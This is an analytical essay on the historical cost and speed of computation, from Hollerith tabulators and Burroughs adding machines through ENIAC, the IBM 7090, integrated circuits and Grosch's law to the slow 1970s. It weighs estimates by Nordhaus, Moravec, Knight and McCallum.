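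Later models improved quickly for a while. The 1890 tabulator cost $5,000. The Automatic Tabulator of 1902 cost $7,500 and handled 2.5 cards a second, nearly five times as many as the 1890 machine. By 1907 a $2,500 Adding Tabulator could do full additions at three a second, about ten times the speed of a Burroughs adding machine. It was faster because nobody had to press keys during the calculation. But someone had to punch the cards beforehand, so the system was worthwhile mainly where an office used the same cards repeatedly.

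### What an addition cost

The cost of an addition can be calculated from the clerk's wage of eight dollars a week, the $359 price of the 1905 Burroughs Model 9, and the speeds in the 1909 comparison. At Nordhaus's 2,000 working hours a year, the clerk's wage is 20 cents an hour. Interest and depreciation on the machine add 3.6 cents an hour.

| | By hand | With the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Time per amount | 15 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
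| Amounts per hour | 240 | 1,440 |
| Clerk's pay per hour | 20 cents | 20 cents |
| Machine per hour | none | 3.6 cents |
| Cost of 1,000 amounts | 83 cents | 16 cents |

With the machine, a clerk worked six times as fast, and the work cost a fifth as much. Wages made up nearly 14 of the remaining 16 cents, so the cost would have fallen by only another 15 percent if Burroughs had given the machine away.

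A faster mechanism would not have helped much either. Suppose the clerk spent two of the 2.5 seconds reading the amount and pressing keys, and the machine took the other half second to print and add. Doubling the machine's speed would save a quarter of a second, or 10 percent of the cost. To save much more, a manufacturer had to shorten the clerk's part of the work.

The calculation assumes that the clerk used the machine all day. At one hour a day, the machine's cost per hour of use rises eightfold to about 29 cents, and 1,000 amounts cost 34 cents. The machine was still easy to justify, because every hour on it replaced six hours of work by hand and so saved a dollar in wages. At that rate, 72 hours of use a year, or less than an hour and a half a week, covered the yearly charge of about $72. This helps explain why production rose so steeply after 1900.

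What happened next shows how completely wages dominated. In 1919 the Victor Model 110 went on sale for $100. Nordhaus's appendix gives it the same addition speed as the 1905 Burroughs, and in 1996 dollars it was about eight times cheaper, at $712 instead of $5,630. Yet his figures imply that an hour of calculation, with the operator included, cost about $3.20 in 1996 dollars on the Burroughs and $3.40 on the Victor. The saving on the machine was smaller than the rise in the operator's pay. (The speed of the Victor is a general figure for machines of its type, so the comparison is approximate.)

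With punched cards, a faster machine cut costs in proportion to its speed, or nearly so, because the machine was most of the cost and the operator no longer limited how fast it ran. At the same rates of interest and depreciation, the $5,000 tabulator of 1890 cost 50 cents an hour, more than twice its operator's pay, and tabulating 1,000 cards cost about 36 cents. The automatic model of 1902 cut that to about 11 cents despite its higher price. Both costs per 1,000 cards exclude punching.

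### Tenfold or a thousandfold

Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, estimated a thousandfold gain in speed between 1900 and 1940 and credited it to steady improvements in mechanical and electromechanical calculators. Nordhaus found a tenfold gain. Over forty years, Moravec's figure amounts to a doubling every four years, and Nordhaus's to a doubling every twelve. If Moravec's figure is right, calculation was already improving much faster than most of the economy before anyone built an electronic computer.

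Nordhaus's numbers vary with the measure. In his 2007 data, the median device of 1900 to 1939 was 18 times as fast as a clerk. A calculation cost a fifth as much as by hand in real prices, and a ninth as much relative to wages. Most of that gain came from switching from hand calculation to machines. In his 2002 version, which compares representative machines, speed roughly doubled between 1900 and 1940, while the real cost of a calculation rose by about a fifth, from $4,100 to $5,040 per unit.

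Operator wages can explain why Nordhaus's costs fell so little, but they can't explain the dispute, since Moravec's thousandfold is a statement about speed. Leaving wages out of the costs doesn't bring the two men together either. The Marchant Model M, a calculator of 1935, comes out at $613 of machine cost per unit of computing power in the 2002 appendix, and the Burroughs of 1905 at $634. With operating costs the Marchant is 2.6 times as expensive as the Burroughs, largely because the operator's real pay had doubled. So wages turn a flat line into a rising one, which is a difference of less than a factor of three. (Nordhaus had no reliable price for the Marchant.)

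The choice of machines matters more. The table lists prices and speeds from the 2002 appendix and gives computing power as a multiple of the clerk's.

| Device | Year | Price | One addition | One multiplication | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 1890 | none | 14 seconds | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Odhner | 1874 | $196 | 17 seconds | 50 seconds | 3 |
| Hollerith tabulator | 1890 | $5,000 | 1.9 seconds (one card) | none | 10 |
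| Automatic Tabulator | 1902 | $7,500 | 0.4 seconds (one card) | none | 45 |
| Burroughs Model 9 | 1905 | $359 | 3.3 seconds | 50 seconds | 7 |
| Adding Tabulator | 1907 | $2,500 | 0.3 seconds | 20 seconds | 54 |
| IBM 601 | 1933 | $7,500 | 0.4 seconds | 6 seconds | 38 |
| Marchant Model M | 1935 | $377 | 3.3 seconds | 10 seconds | 5 |

Desk calculators show a gain of five to ten times over the clerk, and punched-card machines show a gain of around fifty times, both far below a thousand. The best machine of 1907 is also rated higher than the best of 1933, though the IBM 601 was much better at multiplication.

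The end date makes an even larger difference. On the same scale, the Atanasoff-Berry Computer of 1942 has 300 times the power of a clerk, and Colossus, the British codebreaking computer of 1943, has about 6,000 times. A comparison that includes the war years therefore shows much more than a thousandfold gain. But Moravec credited the thousandfold gain to mechanical and electromechanical calculators before the war, and these two machines used vacuum tubes.

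The remaining possibility is the speed formula, which certainly distorts some of the ratings. The Marchant adds as fast as the 1905 Burroughs and multiplies five times as fast, yet its rating is lower because Nordhaus applied Moravec's formula to the Burroughs but only rescaled the Marchant's addition speed. With the formula applied to both, the Marchant has about 14 times the power of a clerk instead of five. The tabulators, by contrast, are rated too high. Nordhaus treated each card as a single number of 288 binary digits because the machine read one card at a time, but the machine only added one to some counters.

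The discrepancy is larger for the Model I, a relay computer that Bell Labs completed in 1939. It did ten additions a second, about 140 times the clerk's rate, but its power rating is only ten because it multiplied slowly. Even on addition alone, the fastest 1939 machine in the appendix falls far short of a thousand times the clerk's rate.

Moravec's own ratings don't support his figure either. Nordhaus had no better data for several early machines and kept Moravec's ratings, so they can be compared directly with Nordhaus's estimate for a clerk. These ratings rise about 19-fold from the Monroe calculator of 1911 to the Z2, an experimental machine that the German engineer Konrad Zuse finished in 1939. Moravec's ratings make two accounting machines of the late 1920s twice as powerful as Nordhaus's clerk. For the Z2 to be a thousand times as fast as hand calculation, Moravec's clerk would have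 to be almost 90 times slower than Nordhaus's and take about 20 minutes per addition. Moravec says only that human calculating ability is under a millionth of a MIPS, which is too loose to show whether he assumed so slow a clerk.

The price-performance series derived from Moravec's list also shows a smaller gain, which AI Impacts reads as about a hundredfold in forty years. Most likely, Moravec rounded up generously or drew his line through the wartime machines, and the gain before the war was between tenfold and fiftyfold, depending on whether the work suited punched cards.

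The data do not allow much more precision than that. Only 12 of Nordhaus's prewar technologies have reasonably reliable data, and in 2001 he had verified 10 of the 18 machines then on his list from before 1943. Some of the prices do not come from the period. For Zuse's Z1 of 1938, he used the cost of rebuilding the machine, in 1989 German marks. Estimates of the speeds of early machines differ by a factor of three, which is enough to turn a tenfold gain into a threefold or thirtyfold one. It would take a hundredfold error to turn a tenfold gain into a thousandfold one.

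## Relay, vacuum-tube and transistor computers, 1940 to 1965

The computers of the 1940s carried out long sequences of operations from a list of instructions without anyone intervening, whereas a clerk had to key every number into an adding machine. As with punched-card machines, most of the cost was the machine itself, so faster machines made calculation cheaper.

### Three kinds of switch

Computers do arithmetic with switches that control other switches. Two switches in a row pass a current only if both are closed, and two side by side pass it if either is closed. Engineers can build an adder from a few such arrangements, and its speed is limited by how quickly each switch responds to the one before it.

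A relay is a switch operated by an electromagnet. Current in a coil pulls a metal arm against a contact, which closes another circuit. When the current stops, a spring pulls the arm back. The arm takes several thousandths of a second to move. BARK, a 1950 Swedish computer with 8,000 telephone relays, took 150 milliseconds to add two numbers and 250 to multiply them.

In a vacuum tube, only electrons move. They flow from a heated electrode through a vacuum to a positively charged plate. A negative voltage on a wire grid between the two repels the electrons and stops the current within about a millionth of a second. However, the heater uses power constantly and eventually burns out.

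A transistor controls a current inside a solid piece of semiconductor such as germanium. In the common type, a small current into a thin middle layer lets a much larger current flow between the outer layers. Transistors have no heater, so they stay cooler and last longer than tubes. They are also smaller, so engineers could pack them closely and shorten the wires between them.

Transistors used much less power than vacuum tubes. *Analysis and Trends* (1961), from a survey by the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories, gives about 6,000 transistors or 710 tubes per kilowatt, but the tube figure looks ten times too high. Weik's *A Survey of Domestic Electronic Digital Computing Systems* (1955) lists ENIAC with 17,468 tubes drawing 174 kilowatts, or 100 tubes per kilowatt. Its entry for ENIAC's successor, EDVAC, works out to 71 tubes per kilowatt. A kilowatt therefore ran perhaps 60 to 85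 times as many transistors as tubes.

### Six machines

IBM built the Mark I for Harvard, and the University of Pennsylvania built ENIAC for the Army. The UNIVAC I was an early commercial computer, and the other three machines in the table were large scientific computers made by IBM. The prices and speeds come from McCallum, who took the speeds from Knight's index.

| Machine | Year | Switches | Price | Operations per second | Operations per second per $1 million |
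|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Mark I | 1944 | Relays and rotating wheels | $442,686 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| ENIAC | 1945 | Tubes | $487,000 | 18.2 | 37 |
| UNIVAC I | 1951 | Tubes | $900,000 | 190 | 211 |
| IBM 704 | 1956 | Tubes | $1.71 million | 6,350 | 3,710 |
| IBM 709 | 1958 | Tubes | $2.54 million | 4,370 | 1,720 |
| IBM 7090 | 1959 | Transistors | $2.31 million | 66,530 | 28,700 |

ENIAC came one year after the Mark I and had about 165 times its price-performance. From ENIAC to the 7090, price-performance rose another 770 times over 14 years, doubling every 1.5 years on average. US consumer prices rose by about 60 percent in those years, so the real gain was over 1,200 times and the doubling time was 1.4 years. Measured from the Mark I, the doubling time before adjusting for inflation is 0.9 years, but this combines the jump to electronics with the growth that followed.

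Computers remained expensive to buy. The 7090 cost nearly five times as much as ENIAC but was more than 3,600 times as fast.

### How large the jump to electronics was

The figure of 165 is rough. McCallum's table gives the Mark I's speed to only one significant digit, so 0.1 could mean anything from 0.05 to 0.15, and the jump could be anywhere from 110 to 330 times. ENIAC's price is also uncertain. Weik put it at about $750,000, which would reduce the jump to 107 times.

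The jump was much larger in plain arithmetic. The Mark I did three additions a second and took six seconds to multiply. ENIAC took 200 microseconds to add and 2,800 to multiply, so it was about 1,700 times as fast at addition and 2,100 times as fast at multiplication. The Mark I was slow even for an electromechanical machine because much of its arithmetic depended on counter wheels that a motor turned through a 50-foot shaft. ENIAC was 750 times as fast at addition and 90 times as fast at multiplication as BARK, which used relays throughout.

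Knight's index shows a smaller gain because it also counts memory and waiting time. The Mark I could store 72 numbers of 23 digits, while ENIAC could store only 20 numbers of ten digits. This difference alone makes ENIAC's lead two or three times smaller in Knight's index. ENIAC also read data from punched cards at about 1,000 numbers a minute, and it could have done 300 additions in the time it took to read one number.

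The comparison also overstates ENIAC's advantage because the Mark I was such poor value. On Nordhaus's scale, ENIAC did the work of about 2,700 clerks and cost $51 an hour to own and run, or 1.9 cents for an hour of one clerk's work. The same amount of calculation cost 3.4 cents in 1905 when done by a clerk with a Burroughs adding machine. Prices and wages had risen a good deal by 1945, so ENIAC's real advantage was greater than the ratio of these two costs, but far less than 165 times.

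Nordhaus found the same pattern in the typical machines of each period. The median device of the 1940s was 94 times as fast as the median device of 1900 to 1939, but the real cost of a calculation had fallen only 3.6-fold. The cost then fell 34-fold between the 1940s and the 1950s and 23-fold between the 1950s and the 1960s. (His table prints $76.40 for the 1950s, but the growth rates beside it imply 76 cents.) Electronics therefore made machines suddenly faster, but most of the fall in cost came later. His statistical test dates the change in the growth rate to around 1944.

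### Stored programs and magnetic cores

Price-performance rose about a hundredfold in the 11 years from ENIAC to the IBM 704, although both machines used vacuum tubes. Much of the improvement came from better memory.

ENIAC needed thousands of vacuum tubes to store 20 numbers. To change its program, people originally had to reset switches and move cables, which could take days. EDVAC kept its instructions in the same memory as its numbers, so loading a new program was like loading new data. A program could also change its own instructions as it ran, for example to apply the same operation to each number in a list.

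A stored program needs a large memory, and EDVAC's held 1,024 words in tubes of mercury. A device at one end of each tube turned electrical pulses into sound, and another at the far end turned the sound back into pulses and sent them round again. The machine had to wait for a number to reach the end of its tube, but it needed only 3,563 electronic tubes, a fifth as many as ENIAC. Weik put EDVAC's cost at $467,000, compared with $750,000 for ENIAC.

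Operations per second understate the benefit of the stored program because they leave out the days that users no longer spent on rewiring. EDVAC, which stored its program, took 864 microseconds to add, four times as long as ENIAC, because it handled one binary digit at a time. In McCallum's table, its price-performance is only 1.4 times ENIAC's.

The UNIVAC I also had a mercury memory. It took 282 microseconds to add, longer than ENIAC took, yet it was more than ten times as fast as ENIAC on Knight's index. The gain must have come from its memory and from magnetic tape, which carried data in and out much faster than cards.

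Magnetic cores removed the wait by making every location equally quick to reach. A core is a tiny ring of ferrite, a magnetic ceramic, that stores one binary digit in the direction of its magnetisation. The rings sit where the wires of a grid cross. The computer selects a ring by sending half the necessary current along each of two wires, and only the ring where they cross gets enough to reverse its magnetisation.

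BRL compared types of memory by dividing their capacity in bits by their access time in seconds. The result was about two million for ENIAC's vacuum tubes, roughly a billion for mercury delay lines, and more than a trillion for the best core memories. Core memory was expensive, however. BRL's *IBM 709* (1961) lists the 709's largest core memory, with 32,768 words, at $940,000 and its central processor at $500,000.

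How much of the growth after 1945 should count as cheaper computation therefore depends on what memory is worth. Knight's formula gives a machine with 32,000 words about 40 times the scientific rating of one with ENIAC's 20 words, even if their arithmetic is equally fast. (For commercial work the factor is about 12.) Counting only arithmetic, at the same prices, changes the picture completely:

| Speed per dollar, measured by | Gain, Mark I to ENIAC | Gain, ENIAC to 7090 | Doubling time, ENIAC to 7090 |
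|---|---|---|---|
| Knight's index | 165 times | 770 times | 1.5 years |
| Additions | 1,500 times | 9 times | 4.5 years |
| Multiplications | 1,900 times | 21 times | 3.2 years |
| Divisions | 580 times | 150 times | 1.9 years |

Measured by additions alone, nearly all the progress came in the step from the Mark I to ENIAC. Knight's index is more accurate for large problems, because ENIAC had to punch intermediate results onto cards when they didn't fit in its 20 memory locations. The arithmetic figures are fairer for short calculations that did fit. A doubling time of 1.5 years for this period includes a judgement about memory, so it doesn't measure the same thing as a doubling time for modern chips in FLOP/s.

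### From tubes to transistors

Comparing IBM's vacuum-tube 709 with its transistorized 7090 is a good test of what transistors contributed, because the two machines ran nearly the same programs and came out a year apart. In McCallum's table, price-performance rises by a factor of 16.7 from the 709 to the 7090, compared with a factor of 1.6 for a year at the usual pace.

IBM's figures give a smaller speedup from the 709 to the 7090 than the factor of 15 in McCallum's table. In IBM's *7090 Data Processing System* (1959), a bulletin for customers, an addition takes 24 microseconds on the 709 and 4.8 on the 7090. Multiplication falls from 190 microseconds to 27.8, and floating-point addition from 84 to 14.6. Every arithmetic operation is between five and about seven times as fast on the 7090, and the average is 5.7 with Knight's weights for scientific work.

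The difference probably arises because Knight rated the 709 too low, since faster tape cannot account for it. The 709's tape units read 15,000 characters a second and the best units on the 7090 read 62,500, so tape improved less than the processor did. Knight rated the 709 below the 704, though both machines took 24 microseconds to add and the 709 had better equipment for reading data while it calculated. At IBM's speeds and McCallum's prices, the gain from the 709 to the 7090 is 6.3 times, or about four years of ordinary progress.

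Even that step looks much less unusual over a slightly longer period. The 709 was no faster than the 704 at addition and cost 50% more, so price-performance fell before it rose with the 7090. If the 704 also matched the 709 at other arithmetic, price-performance rose by a factor of 4.2 in the three years from the 704 to the 7090, a doubling time of 1.4 years, which is almost exactly the average since ENIAC. Using Knight's ratings, the factor is 7.7 and the doubling time is one year.

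Other early transistor computers were often no better value than tube machines. IBM's small 1620 of 1959 performed 984 operations a second per million dollars, about a quarter of the 704's figure, and the NCR 304 of the same year performed about 3,100, but the Honeywell 800 of 1960 reached 33,000. Differences in memory explain part of this spread.

Memory also limited how much transistors could speed up a computer. The IBM 7090's magnetic cores had a cycle of 2.4 microseconds, and an addition took two cycles, one to fetch the instruction and one to fetch the number. Faster transistors would not have shortened the addition without faster cores. But IBM credited transistors with cutting the power used by the computer and its air conditioning by as much as 70 percent.

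Progress slowed after the 7090 and then sped up again. The Control Data 3600, the best value for 1963 in McCallum's table, had 2.7 times the price-performance of the 7090, a doubling time of 2.8 years. The IBM 360/65 of 1965 was then 8.4 times better than the 3600 by Knight's index, or 4.5 times if Lias's speed for the 360/65 is right. Over the 20 years from ENIAC to the 360/65, the doubling time is 1.4 or 1.5 years, depending on which estimate is used for the 360/65. Doubling times between individual pairs of machines vary too much to be a safe guide to this average.

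### What the prices leave out

The stated cost of a one-off machine such as ENIAC usually includes research and development, as BRL pointed out. A commercial manufacturer could spread development costs over many machines or charge them to another project. The 7090 took its transistor circuits and other parts from Stretch, an IBM supercomputer project that allegedly lost more than $40 million, according to History of Computer Communications. If development made up half of ENIAC's price, excluding it reduces the gain from ENIAC to the 7090 from 770 times to 385 and lengthens the doubling time to 1.6 years.

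Staff and electricity made up a smaller share of the total cost than they had in an office with adding machines. Weik reported that ENIAC needed at least six technicians to run around the clock. At one cent per kilowatt-hour, its 174 kilowatts would have cost $1.74 an hour, compared with about $49 an hour for the machine. At the naval test station at China Lake, California, the air conditioning for the 709 drew 87 kilowatts, more than the 70 drawn by the computer itself. These costs exclude programmers. The Army's missile agency at Redstone Arsenal employed 49 programmers and two operators for its 709.

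Breakdowns raised the cost of useful work. In 1955 ENIAC ran for an average of 5.6 hours between errors, and its users got 113 usable hours out of the 164 they attempted each week. Each useful operation therefore cost about 45 percent more than the rated speed implies. But 113 hours a week is nearly three times the 40 that Nordhaus assumed, which spreads the purchase price over far more work.

Many customers rented their machines, and McCallum's price for the 7090 equals only 36 months' rent. BRL lists an average 709 at $2.63 million to buy or $55,200 a month to rent, so its price equals about 48 months' rent. At 48 months' rent, the 7090 would cost about $3 million, and the gain since ENIAC would be about 580 times instead of 770. The gain over the 709, at IBM's speeds, would drop to just under five times. Rent usually included repairs, which buyers paid for separately.

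Rent also rose with use, so a busy laboratory paid more per month than the tables show, but less per hour of computing. Lockheed's plant in Sunnyvale, California, paid $52,925 a month for 176 hours on one of its 709s, or $301 an hour. Further shifts cost 40 percent of that rate, so the average over three shifts was $180 an hour. In a proposal to the Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory, IBM (1959) put the laboratory's bill for a 704 on multiple shifts at $80,000 to $90,000 a month, compared with the basic rent of $32,000 in McCallum's table.

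## Integrated circuits, minicomputers and the slow 1970s

The IBM 7090 contained tens of thousands of separate transistors, and workers had to package, test and wire in each one. An integrated circuit avoids most of that work. The manufacturer prints transistors, resistors and the connections between them onto a thin wafer of silicon and cuts it into chips that each hold a complete circuit. Components made this way became thousands of times cheaper between the early 1960s and 1975. Computers improved much less, and by most measures more slowly in the 1970s than in the two decades before.

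### Why more components made each one cheaper

A chip with five components costs about as much to package as one with 50, so in simple circuits, doubling the number of components nearly halves the cost of each. Gordon Moore, then research director at Fairchild Semiconductor, explained this in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), an article for the magazine *Electronics*. However, one bad component can ruin the whole chip, and a bigger circuit is more likely to contain one. Beyond a certain size, the yield (the share of chips that work) falls so quickly that adding components raises the cost of each working one.

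Suppose a chip costs $10 to make however many components it has, and each component has a 2 percent chance of a flaw that ruins the chip. With ten components, 82 percent of chips work, and each component on a working chip costs $1.22. With 50 components, only 36 percent work, but the cost per component drops to 55 cents. With 200, fewer than 2 percent work, and the cost rises to $2.84. If cleaner manufacturing then cuts the chance of a flaw to 0.1 percent, the lowest cost per component falls to 2.7 cents, reached at about 1,000 components instead of about 50.

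Moore's 1965 observation was about the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest. That number was about ten in 1962, according to his *1995 SPIE Speech* (1995), and 50 when he wrote the article. He estimated that it had doubled roughly every year and expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. The Computer History Museum's *1965* describes the evidence as a line through five points from 1959 to 1964. Moore also predicted that a component would cost a tenth as much in 1970 as in 1965, which means its cost would halve every 1.5 years, more slowly than the number of components would double.

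Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, estimated in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975) that the number of components on the most complex chips had grown about 65,000-fold since the first planar (flat) transistor in 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer designs that left less of the chip's surface unused.

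Moore thought design could contribute only another factor of four, because the best memory chips already had almost no wasted space. The other two sources had together doubled the number of components every 1.7 years. He predicted that growth would slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. Nordhaus gives the revised figure as 18 months, but Moore wrote two years.

### From cheaper components to cheaper computers

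Moore's law, as people later called this trend, describes the number of components on a chip, not the speed or cost of a computer. Smaller components can also switch faster, which adds to the gain from having more of them. But a computer needs disks, printers, a cabinet and software, and chips do little to make these cheaper.

Computer power can therefore grow faster or slower than Moore's law implies. Nordhaus found that it grew 18 percentage points a year faster from 1982 to 2001. In the 1970s, computers improved far more slowly than chips. Computing costs began to fall before integrated circuits, with price-performance rising 770-fold between ENIAC and the 7090.

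Although components were getting cheaper, *The Trends in Data Processing Costs* (Goldblum, 1980) reported that most users were paying more for data processing every year. Software was a growing part of the work. *Computer Processors and Peripherals* (Gordon, 1990) notes that IBM supplied about 6,000 lines of program code with its 650 computer in 1954. The operating system for its 360 series had more than five million lines by the late 1960s. IBM included this software in the price of the machine until 1969, when it began to charge separately for some of it, and by the end of the 1970s it charged separately for all of it. Hardware prices from the start of the decade therefore include some software that prices from the end do not, so comparing them makes progress look slightly faster than it was.

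### Grosch's law

In the 1950s and 1960s the usual way to get cheaper computation was to use a bigger computer. Herbert Grosch, a computer scientist, put this as a rule in 1953: to do a calculation ten times as cheaply, you must do it a hundred times as fast. If S is a machine's speed and C its cost, then

S = k × C²

where k is a constant for machines of the same date. Price-performance is S ÷ C = k × C, so a machine that costs twice as much gives twice the speed per dollar.

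The Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025) quotes Grosch's example. A multiplication cost four cents on a desk calculator, while a large computer did a million an hour for $400, or 0.04 cents each. The computer was 100 times as cheap per multiplication, so by Grosch's law it should have been 10,000 times as fast. That implies the calculator did 100 multiplications an hour, a reasonable rate for someone who had to enter the numbers and write down the answers.

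In Knight's data from the 1950s and early 1960s, speed rose roughly with the square of cost, as Grosch's law predicts. For 1963 to 1967, he found that speed rose with cost to the power of 2.5 for one kind of work and 3.1 for the other, and The Shape of Code gets similar results from the same data. With an exponent of three, twice the money buys eight times the speed, so large machines were even better value than Grosch had claimed.

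This evidence has several weaknesses. Knight fitted all the years of his first period together, and when The Shape of Code fits them separately, the exponents are not close to two. Knight also left out machines that looked overpriced, about half of his list by Gordon's estimate.

The exponent also depends on the speed index, and Knight's index favours machines with large memories. IBM's 360/65 cost 5.2 times as much as the 360/30, and the difference in their speeds implies an exponent of 2.7 on Knight's index but only 1.7 by Lias's figures. By either measure, the larger machine provided more speed for the money.

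While the law held, the rate of progress also depended on whether the buyer kept speed or rent fixed. In The Shape of Code's fit for 1953 to 1961, a dollar bought 15 percent more time each year on a machine of given speed. For the same set of machines, the fit's exponent of 2.38 for commercial work implies that a customer paying the same rent could get about 40 percent more speed each year.

### Small computers overtake large ones

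A minicomputer was a smaller, cheaper computer that a laboratory or department could buy for itself. Digital Equipment Corporation's PDP-8 of 1965 was an early success, and its PDP-11 and VAX series followed. Microcomputers, built around a single-chip processor, arrived in the mid-1970s. The prices and speeds below come from McCallum and are not adjusted for inflation.

| Machine | Year | Type | Price | MIPS | MIPS per $1 million |
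|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 360/50 | 1965 | Mainframe | $270,000 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| IBM 360/65 | 1965 | Mainframe | $1,625,000 | 1.06 | 0.65 |
| PDP-8 | 1965 | Minicomputer | $18,000 | 0.0013 | 0.073 |
| PDP-11/45 | 1972 | Minicomputer | $45,000 | 0.76 | 17 |
| IBM 370/158 | 1973 | Mainframe | $1,915,200 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Altair 8800 | 1975 | Microcomputer kit | $395 | 0.028 | 71 |
| Cray-1 | 1978 | Supercomputer | $8,000,000 | 86 | 11 |
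| VAX-11/780 | 1979 | Large minicomputer | $500,000 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| Osborne-1 | 1981 | Portable microcomputer | $1,795 | 0.057 | 32 |

The price of the 360/50 is probably wrong, because the smaller 360/40 is listed at $417,000. If the 360/50 cost about $800,000, between the 360/40 and the 360/65, its price-performance falls to 0.17. The Control Data 6600, a supercomputer of 1964, is missing from the table because McCallum's price of $1 million is not credible. Control Data's previous large machine, the 3600, cost twice as much and was one thirty-fifth as fast. At $1 million, the 6600 would have had eight times the price-performance of the 360/65. The 6600 would have had to cost $8.2 million for the two to be equal.

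At first, small machines offered less computing power per dollar than large ones. The 360/65 cost 90 times as much as the PDP-8 but was 800 times as fast on Knight's index. Much of the difference comes from Knight's memory factor, which is only 0.15 for a PDP-8 with 4,096 words of 12 bits. The PDP-8's attraction was its total price of $18,000, which was within reach of laboratories that couldn't afford a mainframe.

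By the early 1970s minicomputers had overtaken mainframes in price-performance. The PDP-11/45 had about 50 times the price-performance of the 370/158, although McCallum's figures probably compare a bare minicomputer with a mainframe that had six megabytes of memory. Comparing the VAX with IBM's 3031 mainframe of 1978 is fairer. By Lias's figures, the VAX was about 80 percent as fast and cost about a third as much, so its price-performance was 2.3 times as high.

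The Altair came four years before the VAX and had 35 times its price-performance. Under Grosch's law, the Altair's price-performance should have been less than a thousandth of the VAX's, because it cost less than a thousandth as much. The factor of 35 overstates the Altair's advantage, because the buyer had to assemble it and the basic kit had 256 bytes of memory and no keyboard or screen. The Altair's speed is also an estimate, and MIPS is a poor way to compare an 8-bit processor with the VAX's 32-bit one. The Osborne-1, a complete computer with a screen and disk drives, had 16 times the price-performance of the VAX.

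Grosch replied to enthusiasts for small machines in Computerwoche's *Grosch's Law Revisited*. He argued that a $5,000 desktop computer soon runs out of numbers to process. Once the owner adds disks, memory, printers and software to keep it busy, it no longer costs $5,000, and the law applies again. He was right that processor prices understate the cost of a working system, but these extras would have had to raise the Osborne-1's price 16-fold just to bring it level with the VAX.

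Later studies found that Grosch's law had failed, at least between different types of computer. *Grosch's law re-revisited* (1985) found that the law still seemed to hold among machines of similar size but not across size groups. *Economies of scale in computing* (1987) found no advantage to size, and *Computer hardware performance* (1989) found the same for mainframes and large minicomputers sold from 1981 to 1985.

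IBM's prices in McCallum's list fit the later findings. In 1981 the small 4331 cost $76,000 and delivered 2.3 MIPS per million dollars. The 4341 cost $257,250 and also delivered 2.3, while the large 3081 cost $3.72 million and delivered 2.0. Among the 360s of 1965, the large model had offered three times the small one's performance per dollar on Lias's figures and 17 times on Knight's. Competition from minicomputers may have forced IBM to cut the prices of its small machines, but the list can't show why the large machines lost their advantage.

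### How slow the 1970s were

From the 7090 of 1959 to the VAX of 1979, price-performance rose about 70-fold, doubling every 3.3 years. It had doubled every 1.5 years between ENIAC and the 7090. Inflation explains some of the difference, because US consumer prices rose about 2.5-fold between 1959 and 1979. Adjusted for inflation, the gain is about 170-fold and the doubling time is 2.7 years.

The estimate depends about as much on the price used for the VAX as on the adjustment for inflation. Moravec priced a 1-MIPS VAX at $100,000, a fifth of McCallum's figure, though the two prices may refer to different configurations or dates. With Moravec's price, the real gain since the 7090 is nearly 900-fold and the doubling time is two years, so the slowdown would be only mild.

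Gordon makes another long comparison using Knight's commercial index at both ends. The index rises from 119 for the IBM 650 of 1954 to 564,000 for the IBM 4331 of 1979, which cost less than half as much. Price-performance therefore grew by 37 percent a year on the logarithmic scale, doubling every 1.9 years before adjusting for inflation. The credit Knight's index gives for memory probably explains much of the gap between this rate and the 21 percent from the 7090 to the VAX. Gordon warns that Knight's weights may have been out of date by then.

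Nordhaus found a slowdown in a much larger sample, but its dates are uncertain. His 2007 regression fits a line that can change slope every ten years. For the segment starting in 1975, the real cost of computation falls by 22 percent a year, so the computation a real dollar buys doubles every 3.2 years. He describes this as slow progress during the 1970s, although the segment runs to 1985. The change of slope in 1975 also falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. In Nordhaus's 2002 version, the slow period ran from 1960 to 1980, and the slowdown in 1960 was statistically significant. He could not explain the slowdown and left its timing and cause open.

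The slowdown falls more clearly in the 1970s for the typical machines in his 2002 paper. The real cost of a calculation fell 94-fold between 1960 and 1970, only eightfold between 1970 and 1980, and then 174-fold by 1990. The typical machine of 1980 was slower than that of 1970, but it cost $41,000 in 1996 dollars, down from $788,000.

### What slowed them down

Part of the slowdown comes from McCallum's change of speed measure around 1972, but large mainframes improved slowly even without it. On his MIPS scale, IBM's 3033 of 1978 had the same price-performance as the 360/65 of 1965, which would mean 13 years without progress. Lias's figures, which are not affected by the change, show a gain of 3.2 times. Consumer prices doubled over those years, so the real gain was about 6.6 times, a doubling every 4.8 years. The 3033's price also included six megabytes of memory, which these speed figures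 do not reflect.

Gordon's price indexes provide a check that does not depend on Knight's formula or McCallum's MIPS. He used a hedonic method to estimate how the price of a given amount of memory and memory speed changed. With 1972 set at 100 and no adjustment for inflation, his index for 1977 was about 62 for mainframes and about 36 for minicomputers. Adjusted for inflation, price-performance doubled about every four years for mainframes and about every two and a half years for minicomputers.

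Mainframe prices then fell sharply, and the index reached 12.6 in 1979, the year IBM introduced the 4331 and 4341. In a second data set, on IBM and compatible machines, the index fell from 57 in 1977 to 19 in 1979. Gordon had only a few new models for each year, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain. But both sets show that mainframes improved slowly until about 1977 and quickly afterwards. Nordhaus's regression could not show this pattern, because its slope could change only in 1965, 1975 and 1985.

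The technology of large machines may also have improved more slowly in this period. In their textbook chapter *Fundamentals of Computer Design*, John Hennessy and David Patterson put the growth in mainframe and minicomputer performance during the 1970s at 25 to 30 percent a year, or 22 to 26 percent on the logarithmic scale. They explain that progress came from both better circuits and better computer designs until about 1970, after which designers depended mostly on better circuits. Their growth figures are for speed and do not account for price. By Gordon's sales figures, the average mainframe cost $721,000 in 1974 and $968,000 in 1984, a fall of about a third after inflation. That would add 4 or 5 percentage points a year to the growth in price-performance.

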